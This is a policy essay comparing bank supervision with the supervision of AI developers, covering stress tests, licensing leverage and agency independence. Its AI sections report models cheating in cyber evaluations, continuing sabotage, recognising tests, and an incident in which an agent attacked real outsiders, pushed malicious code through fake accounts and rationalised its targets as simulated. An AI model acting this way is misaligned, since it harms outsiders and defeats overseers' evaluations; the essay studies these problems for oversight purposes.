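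A measure can also go wrong by putting different things in one category. Michael Hsu, the former head of the OCC, gives two examples in a commentary for the Systemic Risk Centre. Before 2008, markets and regulators treated all AAA-rated securities as low risk, whether they were corporate bonds or complicated bundles of mortgage debt. Before 2023, supervisors sorted deposits into types such as retail and wholesale, but when depositors ran, the important distinction was between insured and uninsured deposits.

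A capital ratio can support a mandatory order despite these faults because Congress and the agencies settled in advance how to calculate it and what happens when it falls. Banks must follow common accounting rules, and filing false figures is a crime. A bank can dispute the value of a loan used to calculate the ratio, but not whether a ratio of 7.9% is below a threshold of 8%.

### The 2009 stress test

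By early 2009, investors had stopped trusting reported capital ratios. The 19 largest American bank holding companies all met the minimum requirements at the end of 2008, many easily, according to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). Supervisors therefore asked how much capital each company would have left at the end of 2010 if the recession got much worse.

Supervisors began with a scenario in which the economy shrank by 3.3% and house prices fell by 22% in 2009, and unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010. Each company estimated its own losses and earnings under those conditions. In *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, the Fed's chairman, Bernanke (2009), said that more than 150 examiners and analysts then spent ten weeks checking the estimates. They looked for over-optimistic assumptions, compared similar loans at different companies and ran their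 own statistical models.

The supervisors gave the companies a range of expected loss rates for each type of loan, such as 3% to 4% for mortgages to the safest borrowers and 21% to 28% for subprime mortgages. The projected losses came to 9.1% of all loans over two years, a higher rate than in any two-year period since 1920. Bernanke compared this with outside estimates, including the International Monetary Fund's estimate of about 8%.

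The calculation went roughly as follows:

- The 19 companies would lose $599 billion in 2009 and 2010.
- They had already written off $64 billion of this when they acquired other firms, and could absorb another $363 billion from earnings and reserves. That left about $172 billion to come out of their capital.
- Each company had to finish 2010 with common equity of at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets, and tier 1 capital of at least 6%. Because one company's surplus could not fill another's gap, ten of the 19 were short by $185 billion in total.
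- Those ten had since raised capital, agreed to sell assets or earned more than the supervisors assumed, which covered $110 billion. They still needed about $75 billion.

Bank of America alone needed $33.9 billion. The Fed published each company's results, although it usually keeps examination results secret. Companies with a shortfall had 30 days to write a plan and six months to carry it out.

Publishing a capital shortfall can start a run, so a supervisor has a reason to find only small ones, and investors may then doubt the results. The US government promised that the Treasury would supply capital to any tested company that could not raise enough privately, so examiners could report a large shortfall without causing the bank to collapse. The Federal Reserve (2009) announced that nine of the ten companies with shortfalls had filled them by November. The tenth, a car-loan company called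 GMAC, turned to a separate Treasury programme. The Treasury closed the facility it had created for the stress test without investing any money through it.

European supervisors ran a similar test in July 2010 without a common source of public capital. They found seven of 91 banks short of capital, by a total of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two biggest banks passed, but four months later the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of the country's banks. The test also treated government debt too leniently, so the lack of common public capital was probably only part of the problem.

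An AI evaluator could come under similar pressure if hospitals depended on the model it was evaluating. A tested fallback model would make it easier for the evaluator to report a bad result honestly.

The adverse scenario in the 2009 stress test assumed 8.9% unemployment for that year. Unemployment actually averaged 9.3%, although house prices fell by much less than the scenario assumed. The test also did not cover operational or liquidity risks, as Bernanke acknowledged, so it would not have shown whether a bank could survive a run like the one on First Republic.

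### Publishing the stress test models

The Fed now tests the largest banks every year and uses the results to set a "stress capital buffer", the extra capital each bank must hold. Roughly, if a bank's ratio would fall by three percentage points in the test's scenario, the bank must hold three points more than the minimum. If its actual ratio falls below that level, it faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

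For years the Fed kept the details of its stress test models secret. In October 2025 it published documentation of them and asked for public comment (Federal Reserve, *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology*, 2026). Its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) also proposed changes to the models. For the 2026 test, the Fed mostly kept the previous year's versions while it considered the comments. The banks' total capital fell by less in that test than in any since 2020, but the Fed left their buffers unchanged (Campbell, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, 2026).

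The Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. It will now seek comments every year on its scenarios (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*) and on important changes to its models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's results over two years. If the projected fall in a bank's capital ratio grows from three percentage points one year to five the next, its buffer will at first reflect a fall of only four.

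The main objection to publishing the models is that banks will choose their assets to do well on the test. GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reported that critics feared publication would invite gamesmanship. Suppose the Fed's model assumes losses of 4% on warehouse loans and 8% on office loans, but warehouse loans have recently become as risky as office loans. A bank that knew the model's assumptions could switch from office loans to warehouse loans and lower its capital requirement without becoming safer. If many banks did the same, they would all be exposed to the same mistake in the model.

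Banks have a strong argument for more transparency, because a secret formula determined how much capital they had to hold and they had no good way to check or contest it. Their trade groups sued the Fed over this in December 2024. The Chinese financial journalist 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, reports that Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the reforms, said they would significantly weaken the test. Christopher Appel of the advocacy group Better Markets argued that the test was increasingly hollow and that the Fed should stop using it to set capital requirements. He would rather the Fed used stress tests flexibly, to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

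An AI supervisor would face the same conflict. A developer could object to an order based on a secret test because it could not check the result, but publishing the test would let developers train their models to pass it. One solution would be to use secret tests to look for problems, then give the developer the full record of any run behind an order. The supervisor would have to keep writing new tests to replace the ones it disclosed.

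### What an AI evaluation can establish

Hsu warns that an AI evaluation is technically very different from the validation banks do on their own financial models. A mortgage-loss model has one task, and the bank can check its estimates against what borrowers later do, whereas a general-purpose AI model can be used for a wide range of tasks, including many that nobody thought to test.

A model's score in a capability test depends on how hard the evaluator tries to bring out its abilities. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises research showing that letting an agent use more computing power changes its measured ability, which tasks it can solve and even how fast the whole field appears to advance. Accounting rules define a bank's capital, but evaluators have no such rule for how much computing power to give a model in a hacking test. UK AISI also found that models cheated in all of its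 cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators have to read the records of a run to tell what skill a high score represents.

The wider research has similar weaknesses. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 published tests of language models and found that only about 16% used statistical methods to compare results. In many of the others, one model's lead over another could have been due to chance.

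UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes finding out whether a model *will* misbehave as a significantly harder scientific problem than finding out what it can do. The result can depend heavily on how the evaluator sets up the opportunity to misbehave. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed case of models sabotaging safety research, although some often refused to help with the research. Later the same month, UK AISI reported testing whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 4%, while Opus 4.7 never did. UK AISI advised caution about these results because its tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour and models were increasingly aware of being tested.

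When testers find no way through a safeguard, the result shows only that they failed in the time they had. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass despite extensive testing before the release. In February 2026 UK AISI described an automated attack that worked against the best-defended systems. In October it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that the protection might not survive further training.

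| Test | What a bad result proves | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can do the dangerous task | Whether it could do the task with more computing power or better instructions |
| Conduct | The model misbehaved in this situation | Whether it would misbehave in other situations, or when it did not suspect a test |
| Safeguards | Someone got past the defences | Whether a more skilled or patient attacker could |

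A supervisor that wants to stop something needs a bad result, and a well-documented bad result is hard to dispute. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked, so the argument was over how serious it was. A supervisor would have a much weaker case if it had to certify that a model was safe.

### From a test score to expected harm

A stress test estimates a bank's loss in dollars, which a supervisor can subtract from the bank's capital. An AI evaluation usually produces a rate, such as the share of runs in which a model misbehaved. To estimate expected harm from that rate, a supervisor would also need to know how often the situation arises in real use, how often other defences stop the model, and how much damage a successful attempt does.

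The same test score can be consistent with very different rates of successful break-ins. Suppose an agent tries to break into an outsider's computer in one of 300 simulated runs, and the developer gives it 100,000 similar tasks a month. At the same rate, it would make about 330 attempts a month, and if monitoring stopped 99% of them, about three would succeed. But evaluators usually design their scenarios to make misbehavior more likely. If ordinary tasks were 100 times less likely to lead to an attempt, one would succeed about every two and a half years.

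A model with a perfect score could still do considerable harm. If it never misbehaves in 300 independent runs, the result shows with 95% confidence only that its true rate of misbehavior is below about 1%. At that rate, an agent that does 100,000 tasks a month could misbehave up to about 1,000 times a month.

Bank supervisors estimate loss rates from records of millions of loans and decades of recessions, but most known cases of AI agents harming outsiders date from 2026. A reporting requirement would gradually help by letting a supervisor compare what happened in tests with what happened in use.

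It might be possible to choose a threshold without solving all this first. Bernanke conceded that no measure of capital adequacy was universally accepted. The Fed took its 6% target from existing rules, partly because people already understood it. An AI law could likewise specify a standard set of scenarios and forbid a developer from giving an agent open internet access if the agent attacked outsiders in more than one run in 1,000. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but developers would know it in advance and a court could check whether the supervisor had applied it. Frontier developers now mostly set their own thresholds, and the EU's voluntary code of practice has them define their own levels of acceptable risk.

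Juneja and Sane suggest how a supervisor could build such a set for AI systems used in banks. The supervisor would turn incidents, complaints and examination findings into test cases and run them on every important system, much as the Fed runs one scenario on every large bank. A failure at one company would become a test for all the others. This would work for frontier models too, although a set built from past incidents would probably miss new kinds of danger.

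### Window dressing

Banks have long made themselves look safer on the days when someone measures them. One way is to lend and borrow less through repos, which are very short-term loans secured by bonds, just before the end of a quarter and resume a few days later. *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Market* (Munyan, 2015) found that foreign banks temporarily withdrew an average of $170 billion from one large part of the American repo market at every quarter-end. This was about a tenth of that market.

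American banks had much less reason to do this, because their leverage ratio uses average assets over the quarter, while many foreign banks only had to report their position on the last day. But averaging doesn't prevent every way of making a balance sheet look smaller. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, used an accounting device to take about $50 billion off its published balance sheet at the end of each of the last two quarters it reported before failing in 2008.

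In all these cases, people decided to mislead the examiner or the market. People at an AI developer can also game an evaluation, for example by training a model on the test questions. But a model may behave differently because it recognises a test, even if nobody at the company intended this.

### The UK AISI incident

In July 2026, UK AISI discovered during routine tests of hacking ability that some AI agents had targeted real people and organisations. The agents were supposed to break into a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the evaluators had given them open internet access and turned off some of their safety filters to see everything the models could do. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July.

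UK AISI's technical report, as quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the 43 runs with the company's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source software project and created fake accounts to pressure its volunteer maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI knows of no real-world harm.

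During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated. UK AISI wanted to know whether this was an honest mistake. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which reports replays of the incident without a connection to the real internet. The researchers gave the model up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Given all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When asked directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. Even when its notes also included an instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

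The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning". It often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated, and all the bad reasons they found favored the conclusion that would let it continue. They suspected that training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but they didn't have the information about its training to confirm this.

The gap between the model's answers and its actions also matters to a supervisor. A model's answers about its own conduct are a bit like a bank's written policies, which examiners check against its transactions.

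The researchers then ran eight models through 100 new simulated hacking challenges, several times each. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason the model gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Outside the rules or harmful |
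| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Outside the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Outside the rules or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Outside the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly described an attack as wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly described it as hard to carry out. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might attack. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model reached its text limit before the test ended in 153 of its 200 runs.

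### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to say that they might be in a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the explanation.

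Awareness that a test is artificial can also inflate a result. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might have attacked less often if it had believed real people were involved, so its 32% attack rate could be an overestimate.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model said the situation was simulated. A developer could try to dismiss a bad result by arguing that the model knew it was only playing a game, but models have called real situations simulated. In the July incident, Mythos 5 called its targets simulated while it was attacking a real person. OpenAI has also found its models stating that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's own internal use.

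A good result from a model that suspected a test is harder to interpret. Evaluators can make their scenarios more realistic, but newer models may still recognise them as tests. Evaluators can also read the model's reasoning, though this is less reliable if the model convinces itself that a harmful action is acceptable. Anthropic found that in a similar incident of its own, one of its monitors would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look legitimate.

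Punishing deception would help less in AI evaluation than in banking. A banker who hides losses from an examiner can go to prison, and the threat presumably keeps many others honest. A model can't be deterred this way, and its developer may not know that the model behaves differently in tests. A supervisor could still punish a developer for concealing what it knew.

The best remedy for window dressing was to measure banks on ordinary days as well as reporting dates. An AI supervisor could similarly require developers to keep records of what their agents do in everyday work, and compare a sample with the test results. If a model never attacked outsiders in tests but sometimes did in real use, the records would show it. The supervisor could then base an order on what the model had done.

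## Why banks submit to supervision and what would bind an AI developer

Even with solid evidence, a supervisor needs a way to make a company obey. Banks need a public licence to operate, deposit insurance to keep their customers, and sometimes emergency loans. The government can withhold all of these. Frontier developers need much less from the government, so an AI supervisor would need another way to make them comply.

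The standard argument for bank supervision goes like this:

1. The government gives banks privileges that other companies lack: a charter, deposit insurance and access to central bank loans.
2. Because of those privileges, the public ends up with losses that banks cannot cover.
3. The government may therefore supervise banks with wide discretion, and withdraw the privileges from a bank that will not cooperate.

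The privileges are valuable. If a bank with $100 billion of deposits lost its insurance and had to pay half a percentage point more interest to keep its depositors, it would spend an extra $500 million a year. Many depositors would probably leave anyway. Menand points out that the Federal Reserve can also refuse to lend to a bank without giving a reason.

### Banks as issuers of money

Menand thinks that banks are unusual because they create money, and that the standard argument overlooks this. When a bank lends a builder $1 million, it normally just adds $1 million to the builder's account, and the builder can spend it like cash. In 2020 there was around $1.8 trillion of US cash, but $15 trillion of bank deposits.

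Menand argues that expanding the money supply is a government job that American legislators outsourced. They feared that politicians would create too much money, but they also did not want a few powerful bankers to control it. They therefore offered charters to anyone who met the conditions and appointed supervisors to watch the banks. Menand compares banks to franchisees and supervisors to franchisors. A supervisor can tell a bank to take less risk because the bank issues dollars, just as a fast-food chain can tell a restaurant how to run its kitchen because the restaurant trades under the chain's name.

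Menand's best evidence is that bank supervision predates federal deposit insurance, which began only in 1933. New York had bank supervisors by the 1840s, and Congress created the OCC during the Civil War. Protecting the federal insurer therefore cannot have been the original purpose of supervision. He also notes that the Federal Home Loan Banks lend heavily to banks but have no supervisory powers, so being a bank's creditor does not automatically make an agency its supervisor.

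### Supervision as shared risk

*Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* (Conti-Brown and Vanatta, 2025) rejects Menand's idea of a lasting settlement over money and argues that bankers and officials have repeatedly renegotiated who carries the risk. Some states insured bank debts before the Civil War, which suggests that insurance and supervision have a longer shared history than the federal dates imply. The national banking laws of the 1860s put much of the risk on shareholders, who could lose more than they had invested if their bank failed. The federal government then had examiners but no fund to cover the losses.

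That changed in 1933, when President Roosevelt closed every bank and staked his credibility on examiners' judgment about which ones could safely reopen. Congress then created federal deposit insurance. Insurance encourages people to take more risk, a problem economists call moral hazard. Conti-Brown and Vanatta argue that Congress uses regulation to eliminate moral hazard and supervision to manage it.

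Conti-Brown and Vanatta also write that Congress gives supervisors problems it cannot solve by statute, such as money laundering and racial discrimination in lending. Menand's theory explains these duties less well. TD Bank's failure to stop drug money, for example, did not threaten the supply of dollars. But Conti-Brown and Vanatta's account explains how supervisors acquired so much discretion better than it justifies that discretion.

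The disagreement affects how far the banking model could extend to AI. If Menand is right, supervisors have unusual discretion because banks exercise a power that belongs to the government. Training an AI model is not a government function, so a developer could reasonably demand published rules and the usual legal protections. On Conti-Brown and Vanatta's account, whether the activity is a government function matters less than whether the public has accepted a risk it will eventually pay for.

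### Applying the argument to AI developers

The first premise mostly fails for AI developers. A company with enough money, chips and skilled staff can train a frontier model without a charter. Its investors and lenders have no government insurance and know they can lose everything. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that a government "backstop" could help pay for chips. She withdrew the remark after a backlash, and Sam Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Developers benefit from government contracts and research funding, but they need these much less than a bank needs a charter.

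The second premise may still be true, for a different reason. If a model caused $500 billion of damage and its developer had $100 billion of assets, other people would bear the remaining $400 billion. Menand cites a similar argument by Leonard White, a historian of public administration, who thought legislatures created bank commissions because the right to sue an insolvent bank was worthless to its victims. The argument is stronger for AI if the harm includes deaths, which no payment can undo.

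This reply justifies some kind of oversight, but it would also apply to a chemical plant or a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, and governments control many such places mainly through detailed rules. Giving supervisors wide discretion needs a further argument, and the best one is probably that rules cannot keep up with change. Menand describes scholars who defend bank supervision this way, although he thinks their account is incomplete. The argument fits AI well, since a law drafted in 2023 would probably have included little about agents that break into government websites.

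Congress has already extended bank-style supervision to companies without bank charters. In 2010 it let a council of regulators place a financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's failure could threaten the financial system. The council designated four companies, including the insurers AIG and MetLife. MetLife persuaded a court to cancel its designation in 2016, and by late 2018 the council had released the other three. Congress can therefore impose supervision without offering a privilege in return, but companies will try to leave if they lose nothing by doing so.

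### Nuclear plants and aircraft makers

Other dangerous industries accept close oversight even though they have no insured depositors. A private company needs a federal licence to run a nuclear reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at operating plants. The industry does get one public privilege, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits its liability for an accident to roughly $16 billion, funded by insurance and payments from reactor owners. But Congress had already required licences in 1954, so the requirement did not depend on that privilege.

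Aircraft makers can face a limit similar to an asset cap. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration then barred Boeing from making more than 38 of these aircraft a month until its quality control improved. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. Boeing had to comply because airlines cannot fly passengers in an aircraft that lacks official approval.

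These cases show that a government can justify close oversight by pointing to the danger to other people. To enforce that oversight, the government must control something the company cannot operate without.

### Substitutes for a bank charter

| Substitute | What the government could withdraw | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to train | Permission for large training runs | The developer could train abroad |
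| Licence to deploy | Access to the domestic market | It would not cover internal use |
| Chips and data centres | New chips, rented computing power or public land | Chips a developer already owns keep working |
| Federal procurement | Government contracts | They are a small part of a large developer's revenue |
| Export controls | Foreign customers | Foreign competitors could take them |
| Liability protection | A limit on damages | Congress would first have to grant it |
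| Antitrust exemption | Protection for agreements with competitors | It has no value to a developer that will not cooperate |

A licence would be the closest substitute for a charter. The June 2026 executive order disclaimed any mandatory licence, so Congress would probably have to create one. A licence to deploy could also bind foreign companies that wanted American customers, much as a European aircraft needs American approval before an American airline can fly it. It would be less effective against a foreign open-weight model that Americans can download and run themselves. A licence to train could cover models that a developer uses only internally, but the threat to revoke it would be weaker if another country was willing to host the developer's training runs.

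Control over chips can reach some foreign rivals, because a few companies, mostly in the United States and friendly countries, dominate the design and manufacture of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. But it gives less lasting leverage than deposit insurance, which a bank needs every day, because a developer can keep using chips it already owns. Rented computing power would give more lasting leverage than chip sales, since a law could require cloud companies to cut off a developer that defied an order. That threat would weaken as China made better chips of its own.

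The government can easily threaten to end a contract, because it can usually buy from another American developer. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But losing the full amount in one year would reduce the revenue of a developer that earns $30 billion a year by less than 1%. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 even though the government had blacklisted the company earlier that year.

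Export controls put more revenue at risk, as the Fable 5 shutdown showed. But the longer a ban lasts, the more foreign customers will switch to models from other countries. Wells Fargo's asset cap lasted more than seven years, and a threat to keep an American developer out of foreign markets for that long would be hard to believe.

Congress could offer developers a limit on damages if they accepted supervision, then remove it from any developer that broke the terms. Removing the limit would not interrupt anyone's service, so foreign competition would weaken this threat less than a threat to cut off service. Some developers might not value the protection, because they expect few lawsuits or their owners could let the company go bankrupt after a disaster. A limit would also leave victims with less compensation unless developers had to pay into a common fund, as reactor owners do.

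An antitrust exemption would help developers that wanted to slow down together. Competitors that agree to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law, but Congress could protect agreements that a supervisor had approved. Withdrawing this protection would not hurt a developer that preferred to race its competitors. The exemption would also not restrain foreign companies, which would gain on the developers that had agreed to a delay.

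A licence to deploy, combined with control over rented computing power, would probably come closest to a bank charter. Developers fund their research with revenue from customers, and developers without enough chips of their own need to rent them. A regulator with these powers would still have less leverage than a bank supervisor, particularly over a rich company that owns its data centres and keeps its best models for itself.

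### Competition at home and abroad

Foreign competition weakens a supervisor's threat of suspension more when all the leading American developers have the same fault than when only one does. Suspending them together could give the market to foreign companies, so the developers might expect the government to back down, much as very large banks can expect a rescue. If the supervisor suspends only one developer, American competitors can serve most of its customers, as they could while Fable 5 was offline.

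Bank supervisors reduced this problem by agreeing on standards with other countries. In the 1980s American and British banks complained that Japanese competitors could lend cheaply because they held less capital. Britain and the United States agreed on a common capital standard in 1987, and the agreement implied that foreign banks might have to meet the standard to do business in London and New York. The next year a dozen countries, including Japan, agreed on the first Basel capital standard. A similar agreement on AI would need to include China, and inspectors would find it much harder to detect a secret training run than to check a bank's capital.

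A licence also loses value if companies can do the same business without one. Menand argues that American governments weakened bank supervision by letting firms without charters issue something close to money. An AI licence that covered only the largest developers would have the same problem if smaller ones caught up.

### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

A developer may ignore a supervisor's threats if it expects a friendly president to cancel them. It may also fear that a hostile president will use the supervisor to punish it. Congress used to reduce both risks by forbidding the president to dismiss the heads of some agencies without good cause.

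On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed the protection. The majority held that an agency uses executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties, and that officials who use this power must answer to the president. According to DLA Piper (2026), the dissenting justices warned that the president could now dismiss the heads of many other agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

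The Court's ruling makes it much easier to give independence to an AI evaluator than to an AI supervisor. An AI agency that could stop a developer's release would clearly be using executive power, so the president could dismiss its head for restricting a favoured company or for refusing to restrict a disfavoured one. But the Court also said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with Congress's own work. Congress could probably use such an agency to test models and report the results, as long as the agency could not give developers orders.

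The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day, made an exception for the Federal Reserve. President Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, for mortgage fraud she allegedly committed before taking office. The Court voted five to four to keep her in her job during the lawsuit, because the president had not given her proper notice and a chance to respond. The majority also upheld the law that protects governors from dismissal without cause, relying on the example of the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, which presidents did not control.

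The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court might look for similarly old precedents before making other exceptions. Such a precedent would be hard to find for an AI agency. Congress could not safely solve this by giving the job to the Fed, because the Court declines in a footnote in *Cook* to endorse new Fed powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board Forcause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) reads the footnote as a prohibition, which goes further than its wording. The footnote is a risk even on a milder reading, because testing whether a model can help make a pathogen has very little to do with monetary policy.

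The rulings also affect bank supervisors. The OCC is part of the Treasury, and the president could already dismiss its head. FDIC board members have fixed terms but no explicit protection from dismissal, and courts are now unlikely to infer any. Dan Stipano, a bank lawyer quoted in Davis Polk's *Dan Stipano discusses impact of SCOTUS decision on banking agencies with MoneyLaundering.com*, found the two decisions hard to reconcile. He said the FDIC might be able to argue for its own exception because insuring deposits is a "quasi private" function.

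The Fed's supervisory powers are less secure than its control of interest rates. Justice Barrett asked in her dissent whether all of its existing regulatory powers are connected closely enough to monetary policy. Menand's theory would help the Fed because it treats supervision as oversight of the companies that create money, though the connection is harder to see for duties such as preventing money laundering. Just Security's *The Federal Reserve Exception to the Slaughter Rule* predicts lawsuits over Fed rules that do not directly concern interest rates. It also notes that Alexander Hamilton wanted the Treasury secretary, whom the president could dismiss, to inspect the First Bank. That history supports independence for a central bank more than for bank supervisors.

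In February 2025, President Trump had already tried to separate the Fed's two roles with an executive order that claimed oversight of its regulation but not its monetary policy. Tarullo (2025) calls this division unworkable. A president normally enforces such an order by threatening to dismiss people, and a governor dismissed over bank rules would also lose her vote on interest rates. According to CREFC's *Supreme Court Frees Trump to Fire Independent Regulators, but Shields the Fed*, the Treasury secretary has also signalled a bigger role for his department in bank regulation.

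Some people think elected politicians should have this control. Graham Steele argues in Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, that bank supervision is inherently political because it affects who gets financial resources and how much power private companies have. The same is true of supervising AI, and an agency that could halt a major technology would be making choices that voters might reasonably want to influence. The greater worry is that a president could help one developer by having the agency restrict its competitors.

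Congress could limit such favouritism without protecting the agency's head from dismissal. It could require the agency to act when an evaluation reached a defined result, as prompt corrective action requires bank supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls. Congress could also make the agency publish its reasons, and could give developers a quick route to court. *Slaughter* concerns federal officials, so states could create supervisors whom the president cannot dismiss, although Congress could override the states' laws.

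An AI agency might not get a bank supervisor's discretion either. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026) reports that Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority in *Slaughter*, urged the Court to limit the powers agencies can claim under broad statutes. He favoured wider use of the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. A vague ban on "unsafe" AI development would invite a challenge under that doctrine, so Congress would do better to name the activities the agency may stop.

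### Fines and jury trials

An AI agency that wanted to fine a developer for lying about a model's safety would probably have to persuade a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own judges to impose civil penalties for securities fraud. The defendant had a right to a jury because the case resembled an ordinary fraud lawsuit and the penalty was a punishment.

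Bank supervisors may have more freedom to impose fines themselves than an AI agency would, since an appeals court upheld the OCC's in-house fines in 2025. Courts let agencies decide some disputes that the government historically handled itself, and it has a longer history of handling such disputes with nationally chartered banks than with AI developers. *Jarkesy* is less of an obstacle to orders that stop a practice without punishing anyone, so an AI agency could still try to issue such orders itself and ask a court to impose fines.

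## Whether bank supervision works

Studies in the United States and Europe mostly find that banks take fewer risks when supervisors watch them closely. But supervisors have tolerated serious faults at banks that later failed. When depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in one day in March 2023, the bank had not fixed 31 problems its supervisors had found, and the supervisors had used none of their stronger powers.

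It is hard to measure how much supervision helps. Supervisors spend the most time on troubled banks, so closely watched banks often look worse than others. Researchers therefore look for banks that got more or less supervision for reasons unrelated to their condition.

### Banks that rank high in their district

The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each. A bank with $30 billion of assets might rank fourth in one district and fifteenth in another. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses these differences in rank to compare similar banks that receive different amounts of attention. The five largest banks in a district received 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than banks of similar size outside the top five, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), a New York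 Fed blog.

The top-ranked banks held safer loans, had steadier results and suffered less when the industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn less. A Liberty Street Economics post from 2020 adds that the benefits were small in normal times and larger in downturns, so a study of only calm years could easily miss them.

### Savings institutions that lost their examiners

In 1983, the federal office that supervised savings institutions in Texas and four other states had to move from Little Rock to Dallas. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of its 48 staff quit rather than move, leaving two field agents to cover almost 500 institutions.

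*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that the institutions responded by making riskier loans, growing faster and relying more on low-quality capital. More of them failed, and the failures cost more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent institutions.

Savings institutions in other districts faced the same rules but took much less additional risk. The researchers also found no such pattern at similar institutions under a different supervisor, so the damage to the local economy from falling oil prices is less likely to explain the whole result. In 1986 the government sent in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks, and the additional risk-taking stopped.

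The law gave supervisors the same powers throughout. With almost nobody left to inspect the institutions, those powers did little to restrain them.

### Surprise inspections and strict examiners

Passalacqua and colleagues found that after unexpected inspections, Italian banks were more likely to admit that some of their borrowers would probably not repay. In Portugal, Bonfim and colleagues found that inspections made banks less likely to keep refinancing "zombie" firms, which survive only because a bank keeps lending to them. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) summarises both studies and adds a much larger one, based on confidential records of American bank examinations from 2000 to 2023.

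Research has found that supervisors usually knew when a bank was about to fail. Their CAMELS ratings strongly predicted failure within a year. Examinations more than doubled in frequency and length as failure approached, and they often led banks to correct their accounts. These corrections could explain up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years. More than 80% of failed banks had faced public enforcement before they failed, compared with 35% of banks that did not fail.

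Federal and state examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, and federal examiners tend to be stricter. Correia and colleagues used this rotation to test whether strictness affected outcomes. Banks that happened to have a federal examination early in the 2008 crisis often remained under strict supervision, because overstretched supervisors concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled.

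Strict supervision raised a bank's chance of failing during the crisis by 3.2 percentage points, a large effect given that only 3.4% of the banks in the sample failed. Failures rose because supervisors closed weak banks that they might otherwise have left open. They closed these banks about a year sooner, and the deposit insurance fund's losses were lower by about 9% of the failed banks' assets, compared with an average loss of 23%.

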